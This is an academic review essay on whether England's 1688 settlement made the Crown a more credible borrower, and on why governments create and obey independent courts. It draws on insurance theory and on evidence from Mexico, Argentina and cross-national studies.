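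The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence than it looks. The government paid 14 per cent on its first large long-term loan, in 1693, so rates did not drop as soon as William took the throne. Rates had also been falling for other reasons. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, finds that the rate the City of London paid on its debts fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century, much as rates did elsewhere in Europe.

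The amount the Crown borrowed is more informative. If lenders had been refusing to lend to the Stuarts, the first sign of a more trustworthy government would be a larger debt, which is how Pincus and Robinson read the figures. Debt rose partly because William needed more money to fight an expensive war. But Charles II had also needed money badly in 1672 and could not borrow enough.

### Why the Crown kept the bargain

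North and Weingast describe the settlement as self-enforcing, for two reasons. First, a king who broke it risked losing his throne. Parliament's side had executed Charles I in 1649, and James II had fled abroad. The Declaration of Rights, on which the Bill of Rights was based, listed the kinds of conduct that had cost James his crown.

Pincus and Robinson doubt that the threat of revolution did much to restrain the Crown. The threat was not new, and the execution of Charles I had not restrained his sons. Revolution is also so dangerous for the people who start it that a king can expect to get away with a small breach. William vetoed bills and suspended Parliament when he disliked what it was about to pass, and nobody rebelled.

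William also had a financial reason to keep the bargain. He cared above all about containing Louis XIV of France, and the war that began in 1689 took about £5.5 million a year in military spending, three times what the whole government had spent in 1688. Parliament agreed to raise enough tax to pay for the war, which removed much of the reason for cheating lenders. If William had broken the bargain, he would have put the war at risk.

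But kings had fought wars for centuries without giving up power, and Louis XIV gave up none to fight this one. Pincus and Robinson attribute the difference to party politics. The Whigs, who drew support from merchants and manufacturers, wanted a full-scale war against France and would vote the money for it. The Tories, closer to the landowners, preferred a short, cheap war fought mostly at sea. William agreed with the Tories on most other questions, but he needed the Whigs. Pincus and Robinson accept that this does not fully explain why the new arrangements lasted.

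### Why Parliament did not become the new confiscator

Parliament could now have started taking people's property itself. North and Weingast attribute its restraint to the division of power, without assuming that its members had nobler motives than the king. The Crown had to propose any spending and Parliament had to grant the money, so anyone who wanted a favour at public expense had to win over both. Parliament had also dismantled the old royal system for regulating trade in 1641, and many interest groups would have opposed rebuilding it. The Whigs' commercial supporters wanted the common-law courts left alone.

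Parliament could block any change in the terms of a government loan. It represented the wealthy, including many who had lent to the government, so the people with the most to lose from a default had a say in whether it happened.

The settlement protected lenders better than it protected everyone else. Annual tax revenue roughly doubled during the war, and Pincus and Robinson reject the idea that the Whigs wanted a small state. The Tory politician Henry St John complained in 1709 that landowners had borne the whole cost of twenty years of war while a new class of financiers grew rich. In 1696, Tories in Parliament had tried to replace the Bank of England with a rival that would lend on the security of land. Parliament could have undone much of the settlement by passing an ordinary law, so lenders' protection depended on which party held the majority. The royal check on Parliament also weakened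 in the later eighteenth century, although North and Weingast say the balance between Crown and Parliament lasted more than sixty years.

### Who bound whom

In Rogoff's model, the government chooses the central banker who will restrain it, whereas in 1689 Parliament chose the king it would restrain. William had not designed the limits on his power, and he resisted several of them, including the granting of customs duties for only a short term and the statutory protection for judges. He gave up the hearth tax, a charge on fireplaces that had brought James II £200,000 a year, and later told the Marquess of Halifax that the people who had talked him into it wanted a republic. North and Weingast themselves write that the new institutions were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown".

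The financial measures come closer to self-binding. William and Parliament voluntarily set aside taxes for lenders and chartered the Bank because they wanted to borrow, and the Crown gained a power to raise money that no Stuart king had had. By then, however, neither could change the terms alone. The English case is therefore good evidence that a ruler can gain from being bound, but much weaker evidence that a ruler with a free hand will choose to be bound.

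North and Weingast think the Crown nearly won the struggle and probably would have won with a standing army. This fits the start of the Civil War in 1642 better than it fits the Revolution of 1688, when James II had an army but some of its leading officers went over to William.

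## Did lenders believe the Crown after 1688?

A government's debt can grow because lenders trust it more or because it needs more money, and England's government needed more after 1688. Economic historians have therefore looked for signs of trust in the returns on private property and the interest the government paid. Those who rely on these measures mostly conclude that the Revolution changed little, while those who look at how much the government managed to borrow conclude that it changed a great deal.

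### Returns on private property

North and Weingast thought the settlement had made all property safer. Gregory Clark tested this in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996). Buyers of land would have wanted a higher return if they feared the king might seize it, just as lenders charged the Stuarts for the risk of default. If the Revolution removed that danger, the return on land should have fallen.

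Clark tracked the returns on land, houses, tithes, private bonds and other assets that charities owned between 1540 and 1837. Returns did not fall after 1688, and had not moved with the political upheavals earlier in the century. He concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, objects that a grasping king would probably have seized charities' property last. But he too thinks the Stuarts seldom threatened ordinary property. Pincus and Robinson agree, and quote the earl of Nottingham's view that, religion aside, James II had infringed his subjects' property as little as any king since the Norman Conquest. The critics of North and Weingast have largely won this part of the argument.

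Private interest rates also fail to support North and Weingast's argument, because they had fallen before the Revolution. The Corporation of London, which governed the City, took 2,184 loans from 1,203 lenders between 1638 and 1683. Sussman used its account books to calculate the interest rates it paid. By 1681 the rate had fallen to 4 per cent, briefly as low as in Amsterdam, then the leading financial centre. Rates of 4 per cent did not return until the 1720s. At Child's Bank, rates averaged about 4.55 per cent in the 1680s and rose after the Revolution. Stephen Quinn, who studied the bank's lending, argued that heavy government borrowing had driven private rates up.

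Lenders treated the Crown differently from other borrowers. In the years after Charles II defaulted in 1672, investors paid so little for the debts he had stopped paying that the promised interest came to about 15 per cent of the price, while the City of London was paying 6 per cent or less. Private interest rates are therefore a poor measure of trust in the Crown. A low rate also does not prove that a borrower deserves trust, since the City defaulted in 1683, two years after borrowing at 4 per cent.

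### Interest on government debt

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, studied British government borrowing from 1690 to 1790. Interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. In a 2004 version of the paper, they found that the premium lenders charged for risk even increased. British rates rose and fell with Dutch ones, so at least some of their movement was unrelated to England's constitution. Britain also paid no less interest than European states that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

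In the early 1690s, the English Crown had to offer 10 per cent on short loans, while France offered 5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the view that limits on a ruler make him a better borrower. Cox explains the difference by arguing that lenders care whether a borrower can find the money as well as whether he is honest. Continental kings controlled their taxes, so they could raise more if a debt became hard to service. An English king had to ask Parliament, and a lender might well doubt that it would agree.

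Cox also thinks interest rates hide an improvement in the Crown's credit. Suppose lenders refuse to make long-term loans to a king at any interest rate, and his successor wins enough trust to borrow long-term at 14 per cent. The successor's credit is better, but it will look worse to a historian who compares his 14 per cent with the 10 per cent the old king paid on short-term loans. Cox therefore separates the two kinds of debt. Long-term loans, which nobody had willingly made to the Stuarts, cost about 13.5 per cent in 1694 and 8.5 per cent in 1699. Short-term rates fell from about 10 per cent in the early 1690s to between 7 and 9 per cent later in the decade.

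Pincus and Robinson go further and call interest rates "a red herring", because in their view lenders had simply refused to lend to the Stuarts. Cox is more cautious, because in some models lenders protect themselves both by lending less and by charging more. Even in those models, the amount lent responds more strongly than the rate. He calculates that if the Crown was paying 10 per cent when private capital earned 5, a gain in credibility would produce a percentage change in the amount lent at least twice as large as that in the rate. This can explain why rates did not drop at once, but it explains forty years of high rates less convincingly.

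A cleaner test would follow a single debt from one regime to the next. *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* comes close by tracing, from 1677 to 1705, the yield on the debts Charles II had stopped repaying. The yield is the yearly interest divided by the price a buyer pays, so a claim to £6 a year yields 15 per cent at £40 and 6 per cent at £100. After years in which the Crown paid no interest, Parliament authorised payment to resume. The yield then fell below its level when Charles was paying interest, and soon came close to what investors could earn elsewhere. Buyers therefore paid more for each pound of promised income when Parliament backed it than when only the king did. This is the best evidence of greater trust from any price, but it concerns one unusual debt, and Parliament acted more than a decade after the Revolution.

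Lenders also had to consider whether the new regime would survive. A restored James II might refuse to honour debts that William had run up to fight him. Pincus and Robinson count failed rebellions in 1692, 1694, 1696, 1704 and 1708, and a civil war in 1715. Wells and Wills, in *Revolution, Restoration, and Debt Repudiation* (2000), looked for sudden changes in share prices when the Jacobites, who wanted to bring back the exiled Stuarts, seemed more likely to succeed. Investors reacted when they feared for the whole structure of government. Part of the high interest after 1688 was therefore probably a charge for the risk of a restoration, which a lender could demand even if he fully believed that William and his Parliament would keep their word.

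### Whigs, Tories and the debt

Elections worried lenders as well. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) presents statistical evidence that the government's credibility depended more immediately on the preferences of the party in power than on the constitution. The government's credit became fully secure only after 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of one-party rule. Pincus and Robinson report that when the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government, which set off an international financial crisis.

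These swings expose a gap in the argument that lenders were safe because Parliament represented them. Landowners dominated Parliament, and a default would have let them cut the land taxes that helped to pay the interest. In earlier work, Stasavage argued that creditors were protected because they belonged to a larger Whig coalition, which shared positions on religion, foreign policy and finance. The party's leaders could also make its members vote together. A Whig landowner might therefore vote to pay the debt because he wanted the rest of the party's programme.

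Party control explains much of the rise and fall in the government's credit, but the constitution still mattered. If the king could have decided alone whether to pay, as Charles II did in 1672, lenders would have had much less reason to care who held a majority in the House of Commons.

### Fifty series of data

*Design and evolution in institutional development* (Murrell 2017) is the widest search for a turning point. It uses fifty data series on many parts of English economic and social life in the decades around 1688. For each series, Murrell estimates the years in which its behaviour changed abruptly, using statistical methods that do not assume the date in advance. The year 1688 does not stand out, because change was already widespread before the Revolution and continued after it.

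Murrell also went through the Bill of Rights and the Act of Settlement clause by clause. Most of the clauses that lasted confirmed what was already accepted, and most of the new ones did not survive. He concludes that English institutions developed through long trial and error, as the economist Friedrich Hayek had argued, rather than being designed after the Revolution.

This is strong evidence against the idea that one settlement transformed the whole of English life, but weaker evidence about lenders. If the Revolution mainly changed how the state taxed and borrowed, there is no reason to expect most of the fifty series to shift in 1688, and shifts in the few others would be hard to detect. Cox made much the same argument in response to an earlier draft.

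### Cox's case for a watershed

Cox agrees with the critics that many of the rules North and Weingast emphasised were old, but he argues that other reforms were new and specifies which figures those reforms should have changed. In his account, the Stuarts' worst problem was that Parliament could not trust them to respect its rights or spend its money as agreed, so it gave them little.

After 1689, Parliament granted William the customs duties for successive terms of six months, six months, one year, four years and five years. Cox measures the resulting threat to his income. William received about £2.9 million a year, of which roughly £0.7 million was permanent or would soon become so. Parliament could end the remaining £2.2 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing £2.2 million in a year's time is equivalent to losing £2.0 million today, or 69 per cent of his annual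 income. The same calculation for James II gives 7 per cent.

Parliament also took control of new borrowing. Before the Revolution, a king could borrow first and then leave Parliament to choose between raising taxes and letting him default. William resisted giving up this advantage until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his grants of customs revenue was about to run out. One act of 1689 limited loans secured on a particular tax to £370,000. Anyone could still lend the Crown more, but would be repaid only after the authorised lenders, so few had reason to try.

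North and Weingast think lenders felt safe because Parliament gained a veto over default. Cox replies that nobody can hold such a veto when the tax set aside for a loan brings in too little, as often happened. Repaying the loan then requires a new tax, which both the Crown and Parliament must approve, so either can cause a default by refusing. Cox thinks lenders felt safe because Parliament gained a veto over new loans and could be expected to find the money for debts it had approved itself.

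Parliament still needed a punishment it would be willing to use. Removing a king could start a civil war, and cutting off his money while his army was in the field could lose the war with France. Making ministers answer for everything the Crown did was far less risky, because Parliament could force out a minister by threatening to withhold money and would rarely have to carry out the threat. The poet John Dryden had seen in 1681 how much power this would take from the Crown, writing that to say the king must always act on advice "is in effect to say he can neither do wrong nor right".

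Cox finds sharp changes in most of the figures that these reforms should have affected:

| | Before the Revolution | After the Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Loans authorised by Parliament each year, as a share of Crown income | 5.3 per cent, 1685–88 | 74.8 per cent, 1688–90; 46.4 per cent, 1699–1700 |
| Tax receipts | Average of £1.53 million a year, 1665–85 | More than twice that by 1695, three times by 1700 |
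| Long-term government debt | None | £1.2 million in 1695, £4.1 million in 1705, £29.6 million in 1715 |
| Average investment in roads and rivers | £5,000, 1660–88 | £11,600, 1689–1749 |

Cox argues against attributing the borrowing to the war, because Parliament authorised no loans during Charles II's war with the Dutch from 1672 to 1674, yet continued to authorise large ones in 1699 and 1700, when England was at peace. But authorised loans show who controlled borrowing, not what lenders thought, since earlier kings had often borrowed without Parliament's approval. The appearance of long-term debt is better evidence of what lenders thought, because the Stuarts had also wanted long-term loans and lenders had not given them any.

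The last row of the table, which draws on work by Dan Bogart, concerns projects that needed the state's permission. The builder of a toll road had to worry that the king would later seize it or sell someone else a competing right. In an example Cox gives, the best amount to invest rises with the square of the chance that the king will respect the builder's rights, so an increase in that chance from 80 to 90 per cent raises investment by about a quarter. Builders completed about as much work between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years before the Revolution.

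This boom came partly from trust and partly from permission becoming easier to get. Parliament met every year, and the share of proposed laws that passed rose from 30 per cent or less under the later Stuarts to 59 per cent between 1701 and 1715. Pincus and Robinson give more weight to this effect of the Revolution. They argue that the Revolution moved power to a Parliament that passed more than twice as many laws per session as before, and that the Whigs then used that power to pay for a war and promote manufacturing.

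The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Both use the amount of borrowing and business as their main measure of the change, and both find much of it in practices that developed after 1689. The reforms Cox describes were not complete until 1706, so even on his account, lenders in the early 1690s lent to a Crown whose new limits were still incomplete.

### Judges and share prices

North and Weingast also gave some of the credit to independent courts. Klerman and Mahoney looked for this effect by checking whether share prices rose unusually as Parliament considered laws that strengthened judges' position. Share prices rose sharply around the early eighteenth-century legislation that gave judges tenure during good behaviour. The gains around other laws on judges' tenure and pay were mostly too small to rule out chance.

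This suggests that investors valued secure judges. But the Act of Settlement of 1701 also secured the Protestant succession, which shareholders who feared a Stuart restoration had reason to welcome, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Cox doubts that Parliament protected judges to make private property safer. He thinks it wanted to stop the Crown from using compliant judges to win constitutional cases, as the Stuarts had done. Judges had upheld Ship Money, a tax that Charles I collected without Parliament's consent, and in 1683 they had revoked the City of London's charter, a ruling that helped the Crown influence elections.

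Judges could also rule against the Crown before any statute secured their tenure. In *Nightingale v. Bridges* (1689), Justice Holt held that only Parliament could create overseas trading monopolies. Charles II and James II had removed judges whose decisions they disliked, but Pincus and Robinson point out that William did nothing, although the ruling took a valuable power from him.

The claim that the English state could borrow far more after 1688 holds up under all these tests, and higher taxes do not fully explain the increase. On Cox's figures, government debt rose from about eight months of tax receipts before the Revolution to about two years of receipts by 1695, so lenders were accepting much more debt for each pound of tax. Interest rates did not fall at once, and Britain took about forty years to borrow as cheaply as its best rivals. There is little evidence that the courts held the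 Crown to its debts. Creditors were already lending on a large scale before judges had statutory protection, and they relied on a Parliament that controlled taxes and a party that wanted the debt paid.

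## Why would those in power create courts that can rule against them?

Many governments have set up independent courts that rule against them, and have obeyed those courts for decades. Yet these courts depend on the government for their budgets and for the officials who carry out their rulings. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* No. 78 (1788) that judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". One would expect people in power to resist judicial independence, as William III and his allies did when they voted down bills to protect judges' tenure.

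### A better price for laws

William Landes and Richard Posner's *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975) treats a law as something legislators sell to an interest group in return for votes, campaign money and other favours. A group will offer more for a law that lasts.

Suppose a tariff is worth £1 million a year to an industry. If judges answer to whoever holds the majority, and each year there is an even chance that they will stop enforcing the tariff, it will last two years on average. Without discounting, the industry will pay at most £2 million for it. If independent judges enforce the tariff as the legislators who passed it intended, and the only risk is a one in ten chance of repeal each year, it will last ten years on average and be worth £10 million.

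Legislators who sell a tariff to an industry want judges who will ignore the wishes of later legislators. But the later legislators want those judges to stop enforcing the old bargain, so that they can sell a new one to the industry's customers. Landes and Posner argue that a legislature that undermines its judges lowers the price it can charge for everything it sells afterwards.

But a legislator who votes to punish the judges pleases his supporters at once, while the resulting fall in the price of future laws is spread over all legislators, including some not yet elected. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, argue that the theory ignores such collective-action problems, among judges as well as legislators, and so cannot explain how judicial independence arises or why it lasts.

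### Insurance against losing office

Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, looked instead at what politicians expect to happen after they lose an election. A party that expects to spend time both in and out of office may want a court that restrains the government, because the court would protect it in opposition, even though it would be a nuisance in office. Tom Ginsburg developed this idea in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), a study of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia that compares the court to an insurance policy. In his account, people who draft a constitution without knowing who will govern under it have good reason to create a strong court, because any of them may need its protection.

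Suppose a party gets 10 in each term it holds office with no court to check it, and 0 in each term it is out. With an independent court, it gets 6 in office and 5 out. The court takes 4 from the winner and gives 5 to the loser, because a government that closes a rival's newspapers or seizes its property may do the rival more harm than it does itself good. If the party's chance of holding office in any term is p, its average results are:

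Without the court: 10p

With the court: 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p

The party prefers the court only if p, its chance of winning, is below 5/9, or about 56 per cent. In a two-party system, both parties want the court only if each has a 44 to 56 per cent chance of winning. If one party's chance is 40 per cent, it wants the court, but its rival, with a 60 per cent chance, does not.

The example assumes that a party that loses office loses only the chance to make policy. Some leaders also risk prison, exile or the loss of their fortunes. *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg 2017) distinguishes insurance for a party's policies from personal insurance for its leaders. If a leader who loses office without a court's protection ends up with −20 instead of 0, he prefers the court as long as his chance of staying in office is below 25/29, or about 86 per cent.

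The two kinds of insurance require different things from judges. A court must be able to strike down the next government's laws to protect a policy, while it may only have to give a former president a fair trial to protect him. A leader worried about prison might therefore want honest criminal courts and a weak constitutional court. But a fair trial would do little to reassure a leader who has stolen public money. The worse the consequences of losing office, the more reason a leader has to rig the election instead of insuring against defeat.

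### The winner's temptation

The insurance argument explains why a party would want a court before an election, but not why it would obey one afterwards. At even odds, each party expects a payoff of 5.5 with the court and 5 without it, so both prefer to have it. After the election, the winner gets 6 if it obeys the court and 10 if it ignores it. The promise to obey is therefore time-inconsistent, and if both parties expect the winner to ignore the court, it protects neither of them.

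In *When the Devil Turns …*, Stephenson (2003) models two parties that compete for office repeatedly. Each tolerates the court because it wants the other to do the same. This restraint lasts only if elections are competitive, the parties are patient and dislike risk, and the court's doctrine is moderate. The title alludes to Robert Bolt's play *A Man for All Seasons*, in which Thomas More says he would give the Devil the benefit of law for his own safety's sake.

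In the example, suppose that once one party ignores the court, neither ever obeys it again. If each party is equally likely to win each election, a winner that ignores the court gains 4 now but averages 5 instead of 5.5 in every later term. It obeys only if its discount factor per term is at least 8/9. With four-year terms, that means discounting the future by no more than about 3 per cent a year, which is a demanding condition for politicians.

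Obedience is much easier to sustain when the parties are averse to risk, because a party's results swing between 10 and 0 without the court but only between 6 and 5 with it. Suppose a party values each result at its square root, so the step from 0 to 5 matters far more than the step from 5 to 10. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the stronger party, which is harder to restrain, will obey.

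| Stronger party's chance of winning | If it cares only about averages | If it dislikes risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 55 per cent | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 60 per cent | Never obeys | 0.60 |
| 70 per cent | Never obeys | 0.81 |
| 80 per cent | Never obeys | Never obeys |

Judges need to be moderate because both parties have to find the court worth keeping. Suppose the judges favour one party, so that it gets 8 in office and 7 out, while its rival gets 4 and 3. If each party is equally likely to hold office, the rival averages 3.5 with the court and 5 without it, so it would rather have no court if it cares only about its average payoff. If it dislikes risk as in the table, it will still obey the court, but only if its discount factor is at least 0.80, instead of 0.48. A party that packs a court with its friends therefore makes its rival more likely to ignore the court.

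In this account, the court has no power of its own, and each party obeys its rulings for fear of what the other will do later. The parties could in principle restrain each other without judges, but they would have to agree on what counts as a breach. A public ruling settles that question, and only two parties have to react to it, whereas Barro and Gordon's model relies on a scattered public to react.

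The example also assumes that ignoring the court does not affect the next election. In practice, a government may attack a court so that it can redraw districts or disqualify opponents. If ignoring the court raised the winner's chance of holding office in later terms from 50 to 70 per cent, the winner would average 7 in those terms, compared with 5.5 if it obeyed. It would then ignore the court however patient it was, and a patient party would have more reason to attack the court than an impatient one.

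How patient a party is depends partly on how it is organised. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1997), in *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes*, note that many politicians care less about long-term credibility than about the next election. In a study of Japanese tax cases, they describe how the Liberal Democratic Party, which governed Japan continuously from 1955 to 1993, dealt with this. The party chose leaders who had won election repeatedly and paid them lavishly, partly through illegal funds, so they had much to lose from a strategy that would harm the party later.

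A party can also cheat in ways that are hard to see. Ramseyer and Rasmusen write that a ruling party's ideal judges have a reputation for independence but "actually toe the party line". Where judges spend their careers moving between posts, a government can send unhelpful ones to remote branch offices instead of defying their rulings. The parties in Stephenson's account can punish only the breaches they notice, so this kind of control can continue under a truce that open defiance would end.

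### Rulers on their way out

In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), which covers Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa, Ran Hirschl argues that established elites who are losing control of elected bodies hand power to judges. He doubts that strong courts usually come from competition between evenly matched political rivals. The elites expect the judges, who tend to come from similar backgrounds, to share their preferences and protect them from the new majority. South Africa's National Party had resisted a bill of rights for decades, but came to support one when it saw that white minority rule was ending.

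Hirschl's account differs from insurance between rivals who expect to take turns, because the elite may never return to office. The elite has a strong reason to want a court, but it is less clear why its successors would obey one. If the old elite in the example has a 10 per cent chance of winning any future election, the court raises its average from 1 to 5.1. The new majority wins the other 90 per cent of the time, and the court lowers its average from 9 to 5.9.

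In the United States, the Federalist Party tried this kind of insurance after it lost the elections of 1800. Before leaving office, it rushed through the Judiciary Act of 1801, which reformed and expanded the federal courts, and President Adams filled the new judgeships with Federalists. Whittington's *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* cites the act as a direct response to the party's decline. Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the act in 1802 and abolished the judgeships, although the Constitution gives federal judges life tenure.

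An outgoing elite is better protected if it can still do damage. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, argue that courts, upper chambers and other checks on the majority can make each group in a transition to democracy better off keeping the bargain than breaking it. In South Africa, the National Party still controlled the army and police while it negotiated, so the African National Congress had a reason to offer it guarantees. But this protection weakens as the old elite loses control of the army, so the new majority must by then have some other reason to obey the court.

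### Courts under autocrats

Some rulers who have no intention of facing a fair election also create courts with real powers. Egypt is the best-known case. Gamal Abdel Nasser had nationalised much of the economy, and his successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted private investors to return, but they had little reason to build factories where the president could seize them. In *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007), Tamir Moustafa argues that Sadat's government set up the Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979, with unusual control over its own appointments, largely to reassure these investors.

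Egypt's rulers also used the administrative courts to monitor their own officials. A president cannot easily find out which of thousands of officials are taking bribes or ignoring his orders, and their superiors may be hiding it. Citizens harmed by these officials will report them without pay if they can sue before a judge the officials do not control. Ramseyer and Rasmusen list the same benefit for elected parties.

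Both uses require judges to be independent of someone, but not in every kind of case. The Supreme Constitutional Court struck down election laws, which led to the dissolution of two parliaments, yet it upheld the emergency courts in which the government tried many of its opponents. Moustafa thinks this restraint helps to explain why the government tolerated the court's other rulings. In 2000 the court ruled that judges must supervise elections. The following year President Hosni Mubarak broke with custom by appointing a chief justice from outside the court, and it then caused the government much less trouble.

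Investors can punish a ruler for breaking his word by taking their money elsewhere, as lenders could with the Stuarts. But investors want to protect their own property and may not care what happens to an opposition politician. So an autocrat has a reason to keep his promises to investors while breaking his promises to everyone else.

### What it costs to attack a court

Whittington combines many of these motives in a single comparison. Legislators will attack a court if

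D > U + C

where D is the harm they suffer from rulings they dislike, U is the benefit they get from having an independent court, and C is the political cost of the attack. C is the part of the override cost that comes from outside the court, and U is what the principal throws away along with it.

Independent courts can bring substantial benefits to those in power. In the early nineteenth century, the United States Congress gave away western land so carelessly that it sometimes granted the same plot to two people. The Supreme Court sorted out the claims, usually in a way Congress would have accepted had it known the facts. Legislators can also leave a divisive question to judges and avoid blame for the answer. To get these benefits, they have to accept some rulings they dislike, because the usual ways to punish a court, such as impeaching judges, adding seats or narrowing the cases it may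 hear, also weaken it in every other dispute.

Suppose D is 10, U is 4 and C is 3. The legislators will attack the court because D is greater than U + C. If the judges foresee this and drop one ruling that would have harmed the legislators by 4, D falls to 6 and the court is safe. The central banker in Lohmann's model avoids being overruled in the same way.

C depends on people outside the court. Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add justices to the Supreme Court met resistance in his own party, and Whittington notes that historians often blame such efforts for splitting a majority and derailing the rest of its programme. *Court of Public Opinion* (Stephenson 2004) gives a reason why voters might defend a court even if they have no attachment to judges. Voters often cannot tell whether a law is good for them, and the government will praise its own laws either way.

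Suppose half of all laws are bad, and the court objects to 80 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the good ones. Then four out of five laws it objects to are bad, so voters have good reason to punish a government that ignores its objections. If the court objected to good and bad laws equally often, voters would learn nothing from its objections and would have no such reason to protect it.

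### A ruler who cannot lose

A ruler certain of never losing office has no use for insurance. In the example, p is 1, so he loses 4 to the court in every term and never benefits from it. Even grave personal danger after leaving office would not change this, because he does not expect to leave. Stephenson's mutual restraint also disappears, because an opponent who will never govern cannot retaliate. Voters who cannot remove a government also cannot punish it at the polls for defying a judge.

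A secure ruler may still want investors to trust him and officials to obey him. But Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that these motives also weaken if he can make his promises credible in other ways or monitor his officials easily. They suggest that Japan's Liberal Democrats left judges alone in tax cases partly because the party could change the tax law if it wanted more money. A secure ruler can likewise tolerate honest judges in disputes where he can rewrite the rules afterwards, and has the most reason to control them in cases that could threaten his hold on office.

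## Do independent courts appear and survive where the insurance theory says they should?

If politicians accept independent courts as insurance against losing office, courts should be most independent where elections are close, and a ruling party should strengthen them once it begins to fear defeat. The American states are a good test because they share a national constitution but choose and keep judges differently. *Learning about Judicial Independence* (Hanssen 2004) counts five procedures, all still in use. Some make sitting judges fight elections to stay in office, while others shield them from this. A companion paper, *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?* (Hanssen 2004), finds the most protective procedures in states where the parties were most evenly matched and their platforms differed most. Both results fit the theory, since losing office hurts a party more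 when its rival wants very different policies.

But states seldom change these procedures, because doing so often requires a constitutional amendment. Outside groups such as the American Bar Association have also lobbied for many of the changes. A state's current procedure may therefore reflect an old lobbying campaign more than whether its present legislators expect to stay in power.

### Mexico's ruling party prepares to lose

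The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed Mexico since 1929, and its presidents had dominated the courts. By the early 1990s the party could no longer control state and local politics. President Ernesto Zedillo took office in December 1994 and immediately sent Congress a reform that gave the Supreme Court real power over the government. Finkel argues in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* that the PRI was preparing for life in opposition.

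The details of the reform support her. Before it, when the Court found a law unconstitutional, it could protect only the person who had sued. The reform let the Court strike down a law for everyone if a third of the legislature that passed it asked within 30 days of its publication and eight of the eleven justices agreed. Because of the time limit, this procedure could not be used against any law the PRI had already passed, but it could be used against a future majority's laws. Presidents also now needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, instead of a simple majority, to appoint a justice. However, the reform began by replacing all the sitting justices.

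The PRI could not amend the constitution without votes from the opposition National Action Party (PAN), which demanded a stronger court than Zedillo had proposed. The PRI therefore created the new Court partly to win the PAN's support. *Judicial Reform in Mexico* (Oseguera 2009) considers another motive, the search for legitimacy. These explanations are hard to separate because a declining party needs insurance, allies and public respect at the same time.

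The Court soon used its powers. In 1998, it unanimously struck down an electoral law in the state of Quintana Roo that would have given the PRI a majority of seats even if it won less than 40 per cent of the vote. In August 2000, it ordered Zedillo to give Congress bank records about alleged illegal funding of PRI campaigns, and he complied. The Court had decided only 63 constitutional cases of this kind between 1917 and 1994, but it settled more than two thousand in the years after the reform.

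Ríos-Figueroa's *Fragmentation of Power and the Emergence of an Effective Judiciary in Mexico* (2007) analysed the Court's constitutional decisions from 1994 to 2002. The justices became more likely to vote against the PRI after it lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. They already had most of their new powers by then, but a divided government found it harder to agree on how to punish them. Insurance may therefore explain why the PRI created the Court, but not why the Court grew bolder.

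In *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*, Finkel describes how the ruling Peronists agreed in 1994 to write a stronger judiciary into the constitution, but didn't pass the laws needed to put it into effect until they expected to lose power. The timing is good evidence for the insurance theory, because the same party had already agreed to the reform and changed its behaviour when its prospects changed.

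Court funding follows a less clear pattern. Ingram compared judicial spending in Mexico's 31 states from 1993 to 2009 and found that some electoral competition was necessary, but more of it had mixed effects. Ideology also mattered, and left-wing parties in particular tended to increase court budgets.

### Does the insurance pay out?

A court is useful as personal insurance only if it protects leaders after they leave office. *The Provision of Insurance?* (Epperly 2013) tested this with data on what happened to leaders between 1960 and 2004. Former leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment in countries with independent courts. This supports what most of the literature assumes, but a political culture in which winners do not seek revenge could explain both the independent courts and the lack of punishment.

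Leaders should also want more protection where losing office is more dangerous. In 1970, over 60 per cent of Venezuela's post-war leaders had suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office, compared with 12.5 per cent in Costa Rica and none in India. Epperly and Zeng (2024), in *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance*, and the article it accompanies, combine this danger with the chance of defeat:

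Demand for insurance = opposition strength × (1 + share of former leaders punished)

Across 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, courts became more independent in practice as a country's score rose on a measure that combines the opposition's strength with the share of former leaders who were punished. A country with an opposition strength of 0.4 scores 0.4 if no former leaders were punished and 0.8 if all were.

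Independent courts can reduce punishment, so Epperly and Zeng also tried to isolate the effect of demand on courts. They used only the part of demand they could predict from a country's oil production, foreign aid and the fate of leaders in neighbouring countries. Oil and aid help governments stay in power, and seeing a neighbouring leader punished may frighten a leader without directly changing his own courts. On this estimate, a rise in demand from 0.37 to 0.57, the middle half of the range, increases judicial independence by one standard deviation, a large change. But oil money may free a government from the need to reassure investors, which would weaken its courts for a reason unrelated to demand. A statistical check on the method gave a borderline result.

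### When competition makes courts more useful to the government

A government that fears losing an election can use honest judges to protect itself once it is out of office, or obedient ones to help it stay in power. Aydın (2013) found signs of both in 97 democracies between 2000 and 2008. She measured competition by how close the two largest parties or blocs were in seats, and judicial independence by a survey of experts who rated it from 0 to 10. Her model predicts that as competition goes from its lowest to its highest level, independence rises from about 4 to 7 in a typical advanced democracy but falls from about 6 to 2 in a democracy with weak civil liberties.

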